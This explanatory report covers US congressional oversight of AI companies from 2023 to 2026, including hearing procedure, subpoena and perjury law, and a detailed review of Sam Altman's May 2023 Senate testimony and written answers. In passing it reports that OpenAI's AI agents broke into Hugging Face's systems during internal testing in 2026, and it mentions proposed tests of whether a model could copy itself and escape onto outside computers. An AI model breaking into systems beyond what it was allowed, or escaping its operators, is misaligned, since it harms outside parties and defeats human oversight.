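# Congressional hearings and senators' letters to leading AI companies, 2023–2025

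## What Congress can and cannot make an AI company do

Between 2023 and 2025, members of the United States Congress repeatedly questioned frontier developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the most capable level of the time, in public hearings and by letter. They questioned OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, more than any other. They asked how companies test models before release, what companies forbid departing employees to say, and how chatbots talk to children.

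Congress consists of the Senate and the House of Representatives, and both do most of their questioning through committees. A chair from the majority party runs each committee, and the senior member from the minority party is its ranking member. Congress can get a great deal of information out of a private company, but it has almost no way to direct the company's conduct except by passing a law, which needs the votes of both chambers and normally the president's signature. Even a damaging admission from a chief executive does not give a senator the power to keep a product off the market. The courts treat the power to investigate as part of the power to legislate, so Congress may demand facts it needs to write laws, but an inquiry with no legislative purpose is invalid.

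### From a phone call to a contempt citation

Most inquiries start with a call or an email from congressional staff. The Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Oversight Manual* (2026) describes informal contacts and voluntary cooperation as the "unseen but predominant components" of investigations. Any member's office can contact a company, and the company can legally decline to talk. Outsiders usually don't learn whether they talked.

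Any member of Congress can send an oversight letter, alone or with colleagues. The letter puts questions in writing and normally sets a deadline, which has no legal force. The senders usually publish the letter the day it goes out, but the reply appears only if they or the company release it, so the public often sees the questions without the answers. A recent exchange shows that members cannot penalize a company for replying late. In July 2026 OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, during internal testing. House Democrats then sent OpenAI 23 questions (Stanciuc, 2026, *Congress sends OpenAI 23 questions and a 24 August deadline*). According to Mother Jones' *Don't be fooled—Congress isn't cracking down on OpenAI* (2026), House members had also asked for internal incident logs by 24 August; OpenAI handed over some of them on 31 August.

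Only a chair can schedule a hearing, and the committee first invites witnesses to appear. An executive may decline, or the company may offer someone more junior. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Rules of Procedure* for 2025–26 require seven days' public notice of a hearing, unless the chair and ranking member agree on an earlier date. They also require each witness to submit a written statement at least 24 hours beforehand. That statement, the video and eventually the transcript become public unless the committee closes the session. Witnesses have no right to cross-examine anyone or present their own evidence.

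Some committees require witnesses to testify under oath, and many leave the decision to the chair. The Congressional Research Service notes that most statements to committees, including those at hearings, are unsworn. A witness who lies under oath can be charged with perjury, but willfully lying to a committee is a crime even without an oath.

After a hearing, committee members can send the witness further written questions, known as questions for the record. Minority members can do this as freely as the chair. The committee prints the questions and answers in the official record, often months later. A company faces no automatic penalty for answering vaguely or leaving a question blank, although the omission is visible in the record. For technical subjects, this is probably the most underrated of the voluntary instruments, because a senator has only a few minutes to question a witness aloud,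 while staff can draft precise written questions.

Congress's power to compel a company begins with the subpoena, a legally enforceable order to testify or hand over documents. A company generally cannot ask a court to cancel a subpoena in advance. It has to refuse to comply, wait for Congress to act against it, and raise its objections then. Subpoenas can be broad. In 1960 the Supreme Court upheld a congressional subpoena for "all records, correspondence, and memoranda" of an organization. A committee can also subpoena a third party that holds the company's records, in which case the company may sue to block the handover. Committees can also take depositions, which are sworn interviews, usually held in private, that are not made public unless the committee releases them.

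In November 2023, the chair and ranking member of the Judiciary Committee announced subpoenas for the heads of X, Snap and Discord, who had turned down invitations to a hearing on children's safety online. All three appeared in January 2024.

If a witness defies a subpoena, the committee can ask its chamber to hold the witness in contempt. Criminal contempt of Congress is a misdemeanor punishable by up to a year in prison and a fine. The chamber votes on the citation and sends it to the Justice Department, which claims discretion over whether to prosecute. A conviction punishes the witness but may not produce the documents, so a committee that wants them does better with a civil lawsuit, in which a judge can order compliance and hold anyone who still refuses in contempt of court. A 1978 statute lets the Senate bring such suits in the federal district court in Washington. The Senate sued Carl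 Ferrer, chief executive of the classified-advertising site Backpage, under that statute, and in 2016 the court rejected his free-speech objections. The House has no equivalent statute and relies on court rulings, so its authority to sue is less certain. In theory, either chamber could still send its own officer to arrest a witness, but neither appears to have done so since the 1930s.

### What changes when the majority changes

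Individual members can investigate whatever they like, but they cannot compel a company to cooperate without a committee, and in practice the majority party controls the committees. When the Republican senator Chuck Grassley wrote to OpenAI in August 2024 about its employee contracts, his party was in the minority, so he could only request answers. Five months later he was chair of the Judiciary Committee. House Democrats faced the same limit in 2026 when they wanted AI chief executives to testify under oath. Stanciuc reported that only Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker, could make them do so.

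How freely a chair can issue subpoenas also depends on the committee. The Congressional Research Service's *A Survey of House and Senate Committee Rules on Subpoenas* (2026) covers the rules for 2025–26. Most House chairs can authorize a subpoena themselves, though many must first consult or notify the ranking member. Senate chairs usually need the ranking member's agreement or a committee vote, as on the Judiciary Committee. On the Commerce Committee, which heard OpenAI's chief executive in May 2025, the chair can issue a subpoena unless the ranking member objects within 72 hours, in which case the committee votes. The chair of the Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee has the most freedom of these three Senate chairs and need only notify the ranking member and wait 72 hours. That rule dates from the start of the 2025–26 Congress. In an analysis published by Bloomberg Law,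 lawyers at the firm Jenner & Block called it a major expansion of investigatory power.

On 9 September 2026 the Republican senator Josh Hawley sent OpenAI 16 questions about the Hugging Face breach, with a deadline of 1 October. Business Standard's *US senators call for AI rules after Anthropic researchers' safety warnings* (2026) reported that he wrote as chair of a Homeland Security subcommittee on disaster management. His letter had no more legal force than the one from the House Democrats, but the chair of his parent committee could subpoena OpenAI for the answers without any Democratic votes.

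Democrats won control of both chambers in November 2026, and party leaders promised subpoenas and hearings, aimed chiefly at the Trump administration, according to the Los Angeles Times' *'Lawyer up'* (2026). *The Table Is Set* (2026), a briefing for corporate clients by the law firm Holland & Knight, warned that existing inquiries would gain force once the new Congress convenes on 3 January 2027. The firm expects Richard Blumenthal to lead the Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations. Blumenthal chaired the May 2023 hearing at which OpenAI's chief executive testified, and he lost the chairmanship he held then when Republicans took the Senate in January 2025. Under the investigations subcommittee's present rules, its chair needs only to notify the ranking member before issuing a subpoena.

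### Lying to Congress

Two criminal statutes mainly govern false statements to Congress. Perjury, under section 1621 of the federal criminal code, requires a willful falsehood about something material, told under oath to a "competent tribunal". A committee counts as one only if enough members are present when the witness lies. For sworn testimony to the Senate Judiciary Committee, one senator is enough.

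Section 1001 makes willfully false statements a crime even when they are not made under oath, and it applies to any investigation or review that a committee or office of Congress conducts under its authority. The maximum penalty is five years in prison and a $250,000 fine. The law covers interviews with committee staff, and Holland & Knight's *Submitting a False Statement to Congress* points out that it covers documents as well as speech. The wording is much less clear about how far it covers a reply to a letter that a single member sent without any committee's authority, which is another reason a letter from the minority is the weakest instrument on the list.

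Neither statute is very effective against evasive answers. In *Bronston v. United States* (1973), the Supreme Court held that a literally true answer cannot be perjury even if it misleads, and that the questioner must press for a better one. American University Washington College of Law's *Perjury by Omission* summarizes law professor Ira Robbins's argument that this lets a sophisticated witness safely convey a falsehood by leaving things out. A chief executive with good lawyers therefore has little reason to give complete answers, as long as the answers are accurate.

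Prosecutions for lying to Congress are rare. A 2007 law review article by P.J. Meitl, a former congressional aide who became a federal prosecutor, found that six people had been convicted of perjury or related charges in connection with Congress in sixty years, according to an opinion piece in The Federalist. Verdict's *Will Director of National Intelligence James Clapper Be Prosecuted for Lying* (2013) found that little had changed since. It describes the pursuit of the baseball player Roger Clemens over his denials of steroid use, which took almost a decade, cost several million dollars, and ended in an acquittal after a mistrial. Michael Cohen, Donald Trump's former lawyer, pleaded guilty in November 2018 over a written statement to the congressional intelligence committees. In September 2025 a grand jury indicted James Comey, the former FBI director, over testimony to the Judiciary Committee,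 but a judge dismissed the case two months later because the prosecutor's appointment was unlawful.

Congress can refer a suspected lie to the Justice Department but cannot make it prosecute, so the threat of prosecution depends on who runs the executive branch. Prosecutors generally have five years to bring a charge, so in principle they have until May 2028 to charge a witness over testimony given in May 2023.

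### What the companies already owed, and what they promised

In early 2023 no federal statute required an AI developer to test a general-purpose model for dangerous abilities before releasing it, or to disclose the results of any tests it ran. Existing law applied to particular uses, such as software in medical devices. The National Institute of Standards and Technology had published a voluntary framework for managing AI risk that January. When OpenAI released its GPT-4 model in March 2023, it also published a system card, a report on the model's tests, risks and safeguards, though no law required it to.

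AI companies made their first general promises to the White House on 21 July 2023, when Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed to eight commitments. Eight more companies joined in September. The companies promised to have people inside and outside the firm test models before release, including for biological and cyber risks, and to share information about risks with governments and one another. They agreed to protect model weights, the numerical files that make up a trained model, and to let outsiders report flaws. They also promised to develop ways to mark AI-generated audio and images, publish reports on what their models could and could not do, support research on social harms, and build systems to help with problems such as disease and climate change.

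No law requires the companies to keep their voluntary commitments. The commitments about particular models covered only those more powerful overall than any then on the market, which excluded GPT-4. The companies intended to keep their promises until regulations on the same subjects took effect. No agency was assigned to check compliance, and there was no penalty for breaking them. The Federal Trade Commission can pursue a company whose public promises deceive consumers, though a pledge as loosely worded as "share information" would make a difficult case.

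### Judging an answer, and judging a change

Suppose a senator asks whether a company tested its newest model for help with building biological weapons. "Yes, and in two of the ten trials the model gave useful help" is a new fact if nobody had published it before. "Yes, as we describe in our system card" is a restatement. "We will do so before every future release" is a promise. "We take safety extremely seriously" is no answer. Long replies often mix these, and each part needs its own label. A statement that was new in July may be a restatement by September. A statement labeled a new fact may also be false. Unless documents or a second witness support it, the only assurances of its truth are the company's word and the law against false statements.

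A change in the rules is binding only if it is a law, regulation or order that a company can be penalized for breaking. A bill that a senator introduces after a hearing does not meet this test until it becomes law, and a new company policy never does.

A company may make a real change after a congressional inquiry for reasons unrelated to the inquiry. The July 2023 commitments came nine weeks after OpenAI's chief executive testified to the Senate, but the White House was already at work before he did. Vice President Kamala Harris had met the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Google's parent company on 4 May, twelve days before the hearing. The hearing may have added pressure, but the order of events doesn't show how much.

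The same difficulty came up in September 2026. OpenAI called for mandatory national safety requirements on the day that Hawley dated his letter. A company cannot prepare a response to 16 questions within hours, so the letter is very unlikely to have caused the proposal. The breach, the press coverage and the earlier House requests are more likely causes, and they probably help explain Hawley's letter as well. The most common mistake is to credit an inquiry with a company's change of course when a newspaper story or an accident prompted both. Companies can also make changes before a hearing so that they have something to announce there, in which case the hearing caused a change that came before it. Better evidence would be a company document that gives the inquiry as the reason, or a change at the companies that Congress questioned but not at similar companies that it left alone. Such evidence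 is scarce because the documents are private and members of Congress seldom ask for them.

### The main hearings and letters

| Date | Instrument | Who asked | Whom, and about what |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 April 2023 | Letters | Sen. Mark Warner (Democrat) | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and others, on security |
| 16 May 2023 | Hearing | Senate Judiciary subcommittee on privacy and technology | Sam Altman of OpenAI, with witnesses from IBM and academia, on rules for AI |
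| 6 June 2023 | Letter | Sens. Richard Blumenthal (Democrat) and Josh Hawley (Republican) | Meta, on the leak of its LLaMA model |
| 25 July 2023 | Hearing | Senate Judiciary subcommittee on privacy and technology | Dario Amodei of Anthropic and two academic researchers, on principles for regulation |
| 12 September 2023 | Hearing | Senate Judiciary subcommittee on privacy and technology | Microsoft, Nvidia and a law professor, on legislation |
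| 22 July 2024 | Letter | Five senators, four Democrats and an independent | OpenAI, on safety and employee agreements |
| 1 August 2024 | Letter | Sen. Chuck Grassley (Republican) | OpenAI, on employee agreements |
| 8 August 2024 | Letter | Sen. Elizabeth Warren and Rep. Lori Trahan (Democrats) | OpenAI, on whistleblowers and safety |
| 17 September 2024 | Hearing | Senate Judiciary subcommittee on privacy and technology | Former insiders of AI companies, including a former OpenAI board member |
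| April 2025 | Letters | Sens. Alex Padilla and Peter Welch (Democrats) | Character.AI and two other makers of companion chatbots, on child safety |
| 8 May 2025 | Hearing | Senate Commerce Committee | OpenAI, Microsoft, AMD and CoreWeave, on competition with China |
| 15 August 2025 | Letter | Sen. Josh Hawley (Republican) | Meta, on its chatbots' conversations with children |
| 16 September 2025 | Hearing | Senate Judiciary subcommittee on crime | Parents and child-safety experts, on harm from chatbots |
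| August 2026 | Letter | House Democrats | OpenAI, 23 questions after the Hugging Face breach |
| 9 September 2026 | Letter | Sen. Josh Hawley (Republican) | OpenAI, 16 questions on the Hugging Face breach |

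## The Senate hearing of 16 May 2023 with OpenAI's chief executive

Six months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, the Senate Judiciary Committee's subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law called the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, to testify about rules for AI. The subcommittee's Democratic chair, Richard Blumenthal of Connecticut, and its ranking member, Josh Hawley of Missouri, intended the hearing as the first of a series.

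The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024) is the official record and contains the full transcript. Blumenthal opened the hearing at 10 a.m. by playing a recording that sounded like him, made with software that had cloned his voice from his floor speeches and words written by ChatGPT. He then swore in three witnesses: Altman; Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer; and Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor of psychology and neuroscience at New York University who had founded AI companies and become a well-known critic of the technology. Blumenthal closed the hearing at 12:54 p.m.

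### Thirteen senators, seven minutes each

Thirteen senators asked questions, including four who did not sit on the subcommittee. Each had seven minutes to divide among three witnesses, and only Blumenthal, Hawley and Cory Booker, a New Jersey Democrat, took a second turn. In that time a senator can ask one witness two or three questions on a subject. The next senator usually starts on something else, so an incomplete answer tends not to get a follow-up question.

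Four senators brought things that chatbots had written or composed, but none confronted Altman with an internal OpenAI document. Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, had asked ChatGPT for a tweet telling voters where to go if the lines were long at a polling place in Bloomington, and it gave a made-up address, 1234 Elm Street.

In seven minutes, a senator can get a witness to take a position under oath or show that two witnesses disagree, but can rarely find out something that only the company knows. That requires noticing that an answer is incomplete and having time to ask again. Lindsey Graham of South Carolina, the full committee's senior Republican, did this once, when he asked whether AI could let a drone choose its own target. Altman replied that "we shouldn't allow that." Graham asked whether it could be done, and Altman said, "Sure."

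### Altman's proposal for licensing

In his opening statement, Altman asked for regulation and suggested that the government consider "a combination of licensing and testing requirements" for developing and releasing models above some threshold of capability. Under licensing, a developer needs the government's permission to build or release certain models, and the government can withdraw that permission. In his written statement, *Testimony before the U.S. Senate* (Altman, 2023), he was more cautious and asked for "licensing or registration requirements". Registration could mean only telling the government that a model exists. No senator asked him whether he wanted licensing or registration.

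Altman gave the fullest version of his proposal to John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, who asked each witness for two or three specific reforms in plain English. Altman said he would create an agency that licensed any effort above a certain scale of capabilities and could revoke the license. He would write safety standards with specific tests a model had to pass before release, such as whether it could copy itself and escape onto outside computers. He would also require audits by experts independent of both the company and the agency.

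Graham got the firmest commitment from Altman. He pointed out that nobody can build a nuclear power plant without a license from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and asked whether AI tools should need one too. Altman said yes, and that OpenAI had "been calling for this". Graham then asked about an agency that could put a company out of business by taking away its license. "Clearly, that should be part of what an agency can do," Altman said. Few chief executives would say that under oath, but Altman risked little by agreeing, because the agency did not exist and Graham had no draft law for him to accept or reject. At his next appearance before Congress, in May 2025, Altman warned against regulation that would slow down American AI (Fortune, 2025).

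Jon Ossoff, a Georgia Democrat, said any law would have to define what it covered and asked Altman where he would draw the line. Altman said the easiest measure was compute, the amount of calculation that goes into training a model. He said Congress could set a threshold and adjust it, for instance by lowering it as developers found more efficient algorithms. He preferred a threshold based on what a model can do, which he thought would be harder to write but more accurate.

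Ossoff asked which abilities should count. Altman offered to follow up with Ossoff's office instead of answering immediately, but Ossoff told him to give an opinion, since Altman wasn't making law. Altman named the ability to persuade, manipulate or influence what people do or believe, and the ability to help create novel biological agents.

Each measure has a weakness that nobody raised. A regulator can estimate a model's compute before training starts, but can test its abilities only once some version of it exists. An ability threshold is therefore a poor way to decide who needs a license to train a model, and Altman wanted licenses to cover development as well as release. A compute threshold could miss a small, efficient model that is dangerous.

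Altman's persuasion test also fits badly with what he had just told Mazie Hirono, a Hawaii Democrat. He had said that licensing was "not for what these models are capable of today" but for the approach of artificial general intelligence, a hypothetical system that could match people at most tasks. Yet he had told Hawley that the models' ability to manipulate and persuade was one of his greatest concerns, with an election due the next year. Marcus had cited a study, not yet peer reviewed, which found that opinionated language models change their users' views. If persuading people is enough to require a license, GPT-4 may already have needed one. None of the senators who spoke after Ossoff asked Altman about this.

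### IBM's case for regulating uses

Montgomery asked Congress for what she called precision regulation, rules for particular uses of AI rather than for the technology itself. Riskier uses would face stricter rules, and the law would clearly define which uses were high-risk. People would have a right to know when they were dealing with an AI system. For high-risk uses, companies would have to assess how their systems might affect the public and test them for bias. She said the European Union's AI Act, then a draft, took much the same approach.

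Graham asked her whether the United States needed an agency to regulate the technology. "I don't think so," she said, and when he asked about licenses she said some tools might need one. He interrupted her repeatedly and said he couldn't understand her position. She got to explain it only when Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, took his turn. She said regulators already had authority in their own fields, and she did not want to slow down regulation of present risks. She later gave the example of a company that discriminates in lending or hiring because it relied on an AI tool, for which the law already holds it responsible.

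In the Associated Press report *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman testifies before Senate Judiciary Committee*, O'Brien (2023) described IBM as disagreeing with Altman and Marcus about an AI regulator. That was accurate for Montgomery's prepared remarks, but she softened her position under questioning. She agreed with Coons that existing regulators lacked money and some of the legal powers they needed. When Booker asked whether she could envision the need for a nimble agency that monitored AI, she answered, "Oh, absolutely."

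Hirono made the best objection to IBM's approach. The same tool can write a joke or help commit election fraud, so rules about uses do little to define what the tool's maker should have to do. She ran out of time before Montgomery could reply. The obvious reply is that the law can punish whoever commits the fraud. That works well when the user is a bank or an employer, which regulators can find and fine, but badly when it is an anonymous person who wants help making a pathogen. Licensing, however, would do nothing about a biased hiring tool that runs on a modest model. Congress could have adopted both approaches, though Graham's questioning made them sound like alternatives.

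### Section 230 and the right to sue

Section 230 is the 1996 law that shields online services from most liability for what their users post. Several senators regretted its effects on social media. Dick Durbin, the Illinois Democrat who chaired the full committee, reminded Altman that he had agreed on a podcast that the law's protection did not cover generative AI. Altman said he did not yet know the right answer and that a new technology needed a new framework.

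Graham asked whether OpenAI was claiming that Section 230 covered its tool, and Altman said the company was claiming that "we need to work together to find a totally new approach". Graham then asked whether a person harmed by the tool could sue OpenAI under existing law. Altman said that was beyond his legal expertise. When Graham asked again, Altman answered, "Yes. I think there needs to be clear responsibility by the companies." His second sentence was about what the law should be, although Graham had asked about existing law. When Graham returned to Section 230, Altman said no, he didn't think the company was claiming anything like that.

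Late in the hearing Hawley proposed giving individuals a federal right to sue AI companies, and Altman first responded, "Can't people sue us?" He apparently now assumed that people could sue OpenAI, though earlier he had not known whether they could. Marcus pointed out that nobody yet knew for certain whether Section 230 applied. Altman's answer to Graham did not settle that question, and it probably would not have stopped OpenAI's lawyers from raising Section 230 as a defense in court.

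### Questions that senators let drop

Blumenthal quoted Altman's earlier statement that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, and asked him for his biggest nightmare. He suggested that Altman might have meant the loss of jobs, which was Blumenthal's own biggest nightmare. Altman replied by talking about jobs. A few minutes later, Marcus said he didn't think employment was Altman's worst fear, and that Altman had never said what was. Altman then said he feared that the industry would "cause significant harm to the world" and that the technology could "go quite wrong".

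Coons said the fundamental question was how OpenAI decides that a model is safe enough to release, but he then asked whether it helps to train models on written principles. Altman spent much of his answer explaining why OpenAI releases models at all. He said that a model has to "meet a bar of safety" and that, after training GPT-4, OpenAI spent more than six months on it, partly "deciding also what the standards were going to be". Nobody asked what the bar was, who set it, or whether GPT-4 had failed any tests.

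No one at the hearing compared Altman's spoken and written accounts of outside checks. He testified that before releasing any new system, OpenAI brought in external experts for "detailed reviews and independent audits". In his written statement, he said that outside experts gave "feedback" on each new version. For GPT-4, he wrote that outside safety experts probed the model for problems, security researchers got early access, and the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, made a preliminary evaluation. He did not call any of this an independent audit. A senator with both texts could have asked who the independent auditors were.

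Marcus said outsiders could not judge GPT-4's biases because they did not know what OpenAI had trained it on: "I guess Sam knows, but the rest of us do not." Altman had already told Blumenthal that something like nutrition labels for AI models was a great idea, but no senator asked him what GPT-4 had been trained on.

Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, asked whether Altman would commit not to train models on songwriters' and artists' copyrighted work without their consent. He replied that Jukebox, the OpenAI music model she had mentioned, was a research release, not a product. She moved on to the Copyright Office and then to privacy before her time ran out. The exchange left out a point the journalist Will Oremus made on WNYC Studios' *How the AI Senate Hearing Missed the Mark*, that the companies had already trained their models on copyrighted works without consent.

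Ossoff did better on personal data. Altman told him that people who did not want their data used for training "have the right to do that". When Ossoff asked how that would work for information that companies scrape from the open web, Altman explained that he had meant only what users type into OpenAI's own systems, a much narrower right than his first answer had suggested.

Altman also offered to follow up in private. He told Blackburn that he could send usage figures for Jukebox to her office, and she asked him to get back to her about SoundExchange, a body that collects royalties for musicians. He promised Kennedy a list of safety tests. Kennedy, Durbin, Blumenthal and Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican who had asked no questions at the hearing, sent written questions afterwards. The official record lists no written questions to Altman from Blackburn or Ossoff, so the public cannot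 easily tell whether he ever replied to them.

### What kinds of answers Altman gave

The table sorts his main answers into new facts, restatements, promises and non-answers. Policy proposals don't fit neatly into these classes because they show only what a company would accept.

| Senator | Question | Altman's answer | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blumenthal | What is your biggest nightmare? | Significant harm to the world, with no scenario | No answer |
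| Blumenthal | How do you protect privacy? | No training on business customers' data; other users can opt out | Restatement |
| Blackburn | Will you commit to getting artists' consent? | Creators deserve control; talks continue | No answer |
| Graham | Should an agency license AI tools? | Yes, and OpenAI has been calling for it | Restatement |
| Graham | Do you claim Section 230 protection? | No, at the second attempt | Restatement |
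| Graham | Can someone harmed by the tool sue you? | Beyond his legal expertise | No answer |
| Coons | How do you decide that a model is safe enough? | Over six months of testing; standards partly set after training | Restatement, with one detail that was probably new |
| Kennedy | Will you send the details of the tests? | Yes | Promise |
| Kennedy | Do you make a lot of money? | Enough for health insurance; no equity in OpenAI | Restatement |
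| Ossoff | Which models should need a license? | Compute is easiest to measure; abilities are better | New, but only as a policy position |
| Booker | Will you ever run ads? | "I wouldn't say never" | No answer |
| Hawley | Should developers pause for six months? | No; OpenAI is not training GPT-5 and has no plans to within six months | New fact, in part |

Altman's statement about GPT-5 was only partly new, because he had said at a public event in April that OpenAI was not training it. The press had already reported that he held no equity in the company. His written statement cites OpenAI's published pages for most of its claims about safety, including the GPT-4 system card for the claim that the model refuses more than 99% of requests for disallowed content. Anyone who had read those pages learned very little about OpenAI from three hours of sworn testimony, except which rules its chief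 executive was willing to endorse in public.

### A cooperative industry or a captured committee

Durbin said he could not recall large companies ever coming before the Senate to "plead with us to regulate them". Booker called the hearing one of the best he had attended in that Congress. Last Week in AI's *Decoding the Discussion* took the mood as a sign that lawmakers genuinely wanted to work with industry on safety standards, though it noted that some observers found the exchanges almost too friendly.

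Senators of both parties had concluded that Congress acted too late on social media, and they wanted advice before the next set of problems arrived. They left with ideas specific enough to draft into legislation: a compute threshold, a review before release like the one the Food and Drug Administration requires for drugs (Marcus's first choice), and the right to sue that Hawley proposed. But they reached no firm conclusion on how to regulate, according to CBS News' *Father of ChatGPT* (2023).

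Critics said a leading company was helping to write the rules for its own market. They call this regulatory capture, which happens when an industry bends regulation to serve itself. Econlib argued that a company can stay profitable by improving its product or by getting the government to limit how many competitors enter the market, and that licenses would limit competitors. Emad Mostaque, founder of the AI company Stability AI, told The Verge that regulation always favors incumbents. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, worried instead that licensing would be too weak, and expected it to become a box-ticking exercise that let companies carry on as before without real liability.

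Marcus made the same argument in front of Altman, saying in his opening statement that the big companies' preferred plan came down to "Trust us" and asking why anyone should. He said OpenAI had been founded to benefit humanity "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return", but seven years later was largely beholden to Microsoft. When Peter Welch, a Vermont Democrat, asked what could go wrong with a new agency, Marcus named regulatory capture, in which the government might only appear to act while the burden of compliance kept small companies out. He still supported an agency, provided that independent scientists could examine the systems before their release. He also said Altman's sincerity was more obvious in person than on television.

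Altman had partly answered this before Marcus spoke, when he told Welch that the pressure should fall on OpenAI, Google and the few other leaders, and that rules a company like his could handle might crush a smaller one. Afterwards he wrote that "regulatory capture is bad" and that rules should leave models below the threshold alone, according to an article carried by the Mammoth Times. A high threshold protects small companies, but if it sits above every model on the market, as he suggested to Hirono, OpenAI could keep selling GPT-4 without a license.

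Senators spent far more time on elections, copyright, privacy and jobs than on AGI, and Montgomery pushed repeatedly for rules on current uses. The Verge therefore overstated its criticism that the industry witnesses had dwelt on hypothetical future dangers and neglected present ones, such as wrongful arrests caused by faulty facial recognition, though facial recognition did get only a passing mention. IBM also began by opposing the agency that OpenAI wanted, which weakens the idea that big companies had a common plan. Still, each company's proposal suited its own business. Rules about uses would fall heavily on the banks and employers that deploy AI, and IBM sells to companies, not consumers.

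Altman had also been lobbying. The night before the hearing, he had dinner with more than 60 members of the House and demonstrated ChatGPT for them, CNN reported. Ro Khanna, a California Democrat who attended, recalled him stressing that AI was a tool and not a "creature", and that it helped with tasks, not jobs. Altman repeated both points to Blumenthal the next morning. None of this was improper, and the senators who questioned him were not at the dinner. Quartz's *The executive behind ChatGPT called for Congress to regulate AI* said he had "won the day".

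The hearing did not show whether Altman wanted regulation or only wanted to be seen asking for it, because nobody tested him with a specific rule that would hurt OpenAI. In closing, Blumenthal said that industries come before Congress and declare that "we're all in favor of rules, but not those rules", and then turn out to oppose every rule. He added that he sensed a genuine willingness this time.

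## Written questions sent after the May 2023 hearing

Four senators sent Altman a total of ten written questions after the hearing. Kennedy, Tillis and Durbin sent three each, and Blumenthal sent one. Altman answered them on 22 June, 37 days after he testified (Altman, 2023, *Questions for the Record*). Ten of the thirteen senators who had questioned him in person, including Hawley, sent no written questions.

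### Kennedy: which tests must a model pass?

Kennedy first asked what Congress should consider most when writing AI law. Altman replied that OpenAI supported developing "registration, disclosure, and licensing requirements" for future generations of the most capable models. This clarified his testimony, in which he had proposed licensing aloud but "licensing or registration" in writing. He left out the agency, the revocable licenses and the independent audits that he had proposed to Kennedy at the hearing. He wrote that licensees "could be required" to assess the risks of their own models before release. Until new laws took effect, he saw a role for voluntary commitments on matters such as pre-deployment testing. OpenAI made commitments of that kind at the White House 29 days later.

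Kennedy then asked for a list of the dangerous-capability evaluations OpenAI uses when testing a model. Altman enclosed the GPT-4 system card, which OpenAI had published in March, and cited page 4 for the safety challenges, pages 4 to 20 for the evaluations and pages 21 to 25 for the measures against the risks. The answer restated published material, but it was more useful than most because readers can check it. The system card covered only GPT-4, although Kennedy had asked about OpenAI's testing in general.

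In the third of his ten questions, he asked for "a specific list of tests" that a model has to pass before OpenAI releases it. Altman sent no list but explained how the company decided whether to release a model. OpenAI generally sent a model to a safety board if it expected the model to be much more capable than its earlier ones and capable of new kinds of things. The board analyzed the model's technical and social effects or told employees to do so. Models similar to existing products skipped the board, though they "may still receive a range of evaluations". For some risks OpenAI set a numerical target, such as the percentage of requests in a category that the model should refuse. For others it relied on judgment, and released the model once its understanding of the risks had settled and its safeguards seemed good enough.

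The safety board seems to have been new information. Altman had not mentioned it at the hearing, even when Coons asked how OpenAI decides that a model is safe enough. His written answer also strongly suggests that OpenAI had no fixed list of tests, though five weeks earlier he had urged Kennedy to have the government write specific tests that a model must pass. He did not explain who sat on the board, whether it could stop a release, or whether it had reviewed GPT-4.

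### Tillis: what did OpenAI copy?

All three of Tillis's questions were about copyright. He first asked what main threats generative AI poses to creators and what OpenAI would do about them. Altman described the hopes and fears of unnamed creators, including fears that AI systems might copy their work directly and that large companies would collect most of the profits. He did not say which of these fears he shared, and his plan for addressing them was to keep talking to creators.

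In his second question, which was much harder to avoid, Tillis asked how far OpenAI had kept records of what each version of ChatGPT and Jukebox, its music model, had taken in, so that someone could determine whether copyrighted works were present. Altman replied that OpenAI "keeps records related to these development activities" and had already disclosed that most of the public material came from sources such as Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and Wikipedia. This admission would make it hard for OpenAI to claim later that it had kept no records. But "related to" is vague, and a novelist could not tell from it whether the records would show that OpenAI had trained a model on her book.

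Altman answered Tillis's question about Jukebox by referring him to a 2020 paper and disclosed that OpenAI had been in talks with "a leading music industry organization" around the time of the release. He did not name the organization or include the usage figures he had offered to send Blackburn.

Finally, Tillis asked whether creators would be able to control how their work was used, and what would happen to works OpenAI had already used. Altman pointed out that website owners can already keep their pages out of Common Crawl and wrote that OpenAI was working on other ideas, but he did not address the works already used. Blocking Common Crawl does not affect models that have already been trained, and illustrators cannot block copies of their work on other people's sites.

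### Durbin: children and liability

Durbin sent nearly identical questions to all three witnesses. He asked whether companies could deploy AI without worsening the mental health crisis among children, and what protections that would take. Altman listed OpenAI's practices as of June 2023 but did not mention mental health. He said the company barred users under 13 and required those aged 13 to 18 to have a parent's consent. It trained its models to refuse to produce content about suicide and self-harm, and it checked uploaded images for known child sexual abuse material. It did not sell ads, build user profiles or try to maximize the time people spent on its products. A month earlier, Altman had declined under oath to rule out advertising.

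Marcus, who had no product to defend, was blunter in answering Durbin's question about whether chatbots could be made safe for children at all. In *Replies to Senate Queries*, Marcus (2023) wrote that he did not "immediately see a way to guarantee their safety" and that keeping chatbots from people under a certain age was worth considering. He recalled a system, available to millions of children, that had advised a tester posing as a 13-year-old on how to lie to her parents about a trip with a 31-year-old man.

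Durbin also asked which regulations Altman supported. The reply repeats the answer to Kennedy's first question word for word.

Durbin's last question was what a new liability framework for AI, which Altman had testified was needed, should include. Altman proposed that AI companies, the businesses that build on their models, and users share responsibility according to the choices each controls. A court might consider whether the developer had stated what uses it allowed and built reasonable safeguards, and whether the user had ignored the rules or worked around the safeguards. Altman had already testified that all three groups bear responsibility, and the written answer added ways to divide it. These would suit OpenAI well, because it writes the usage rules and a person who broke them would take on some of the blame for the harm.

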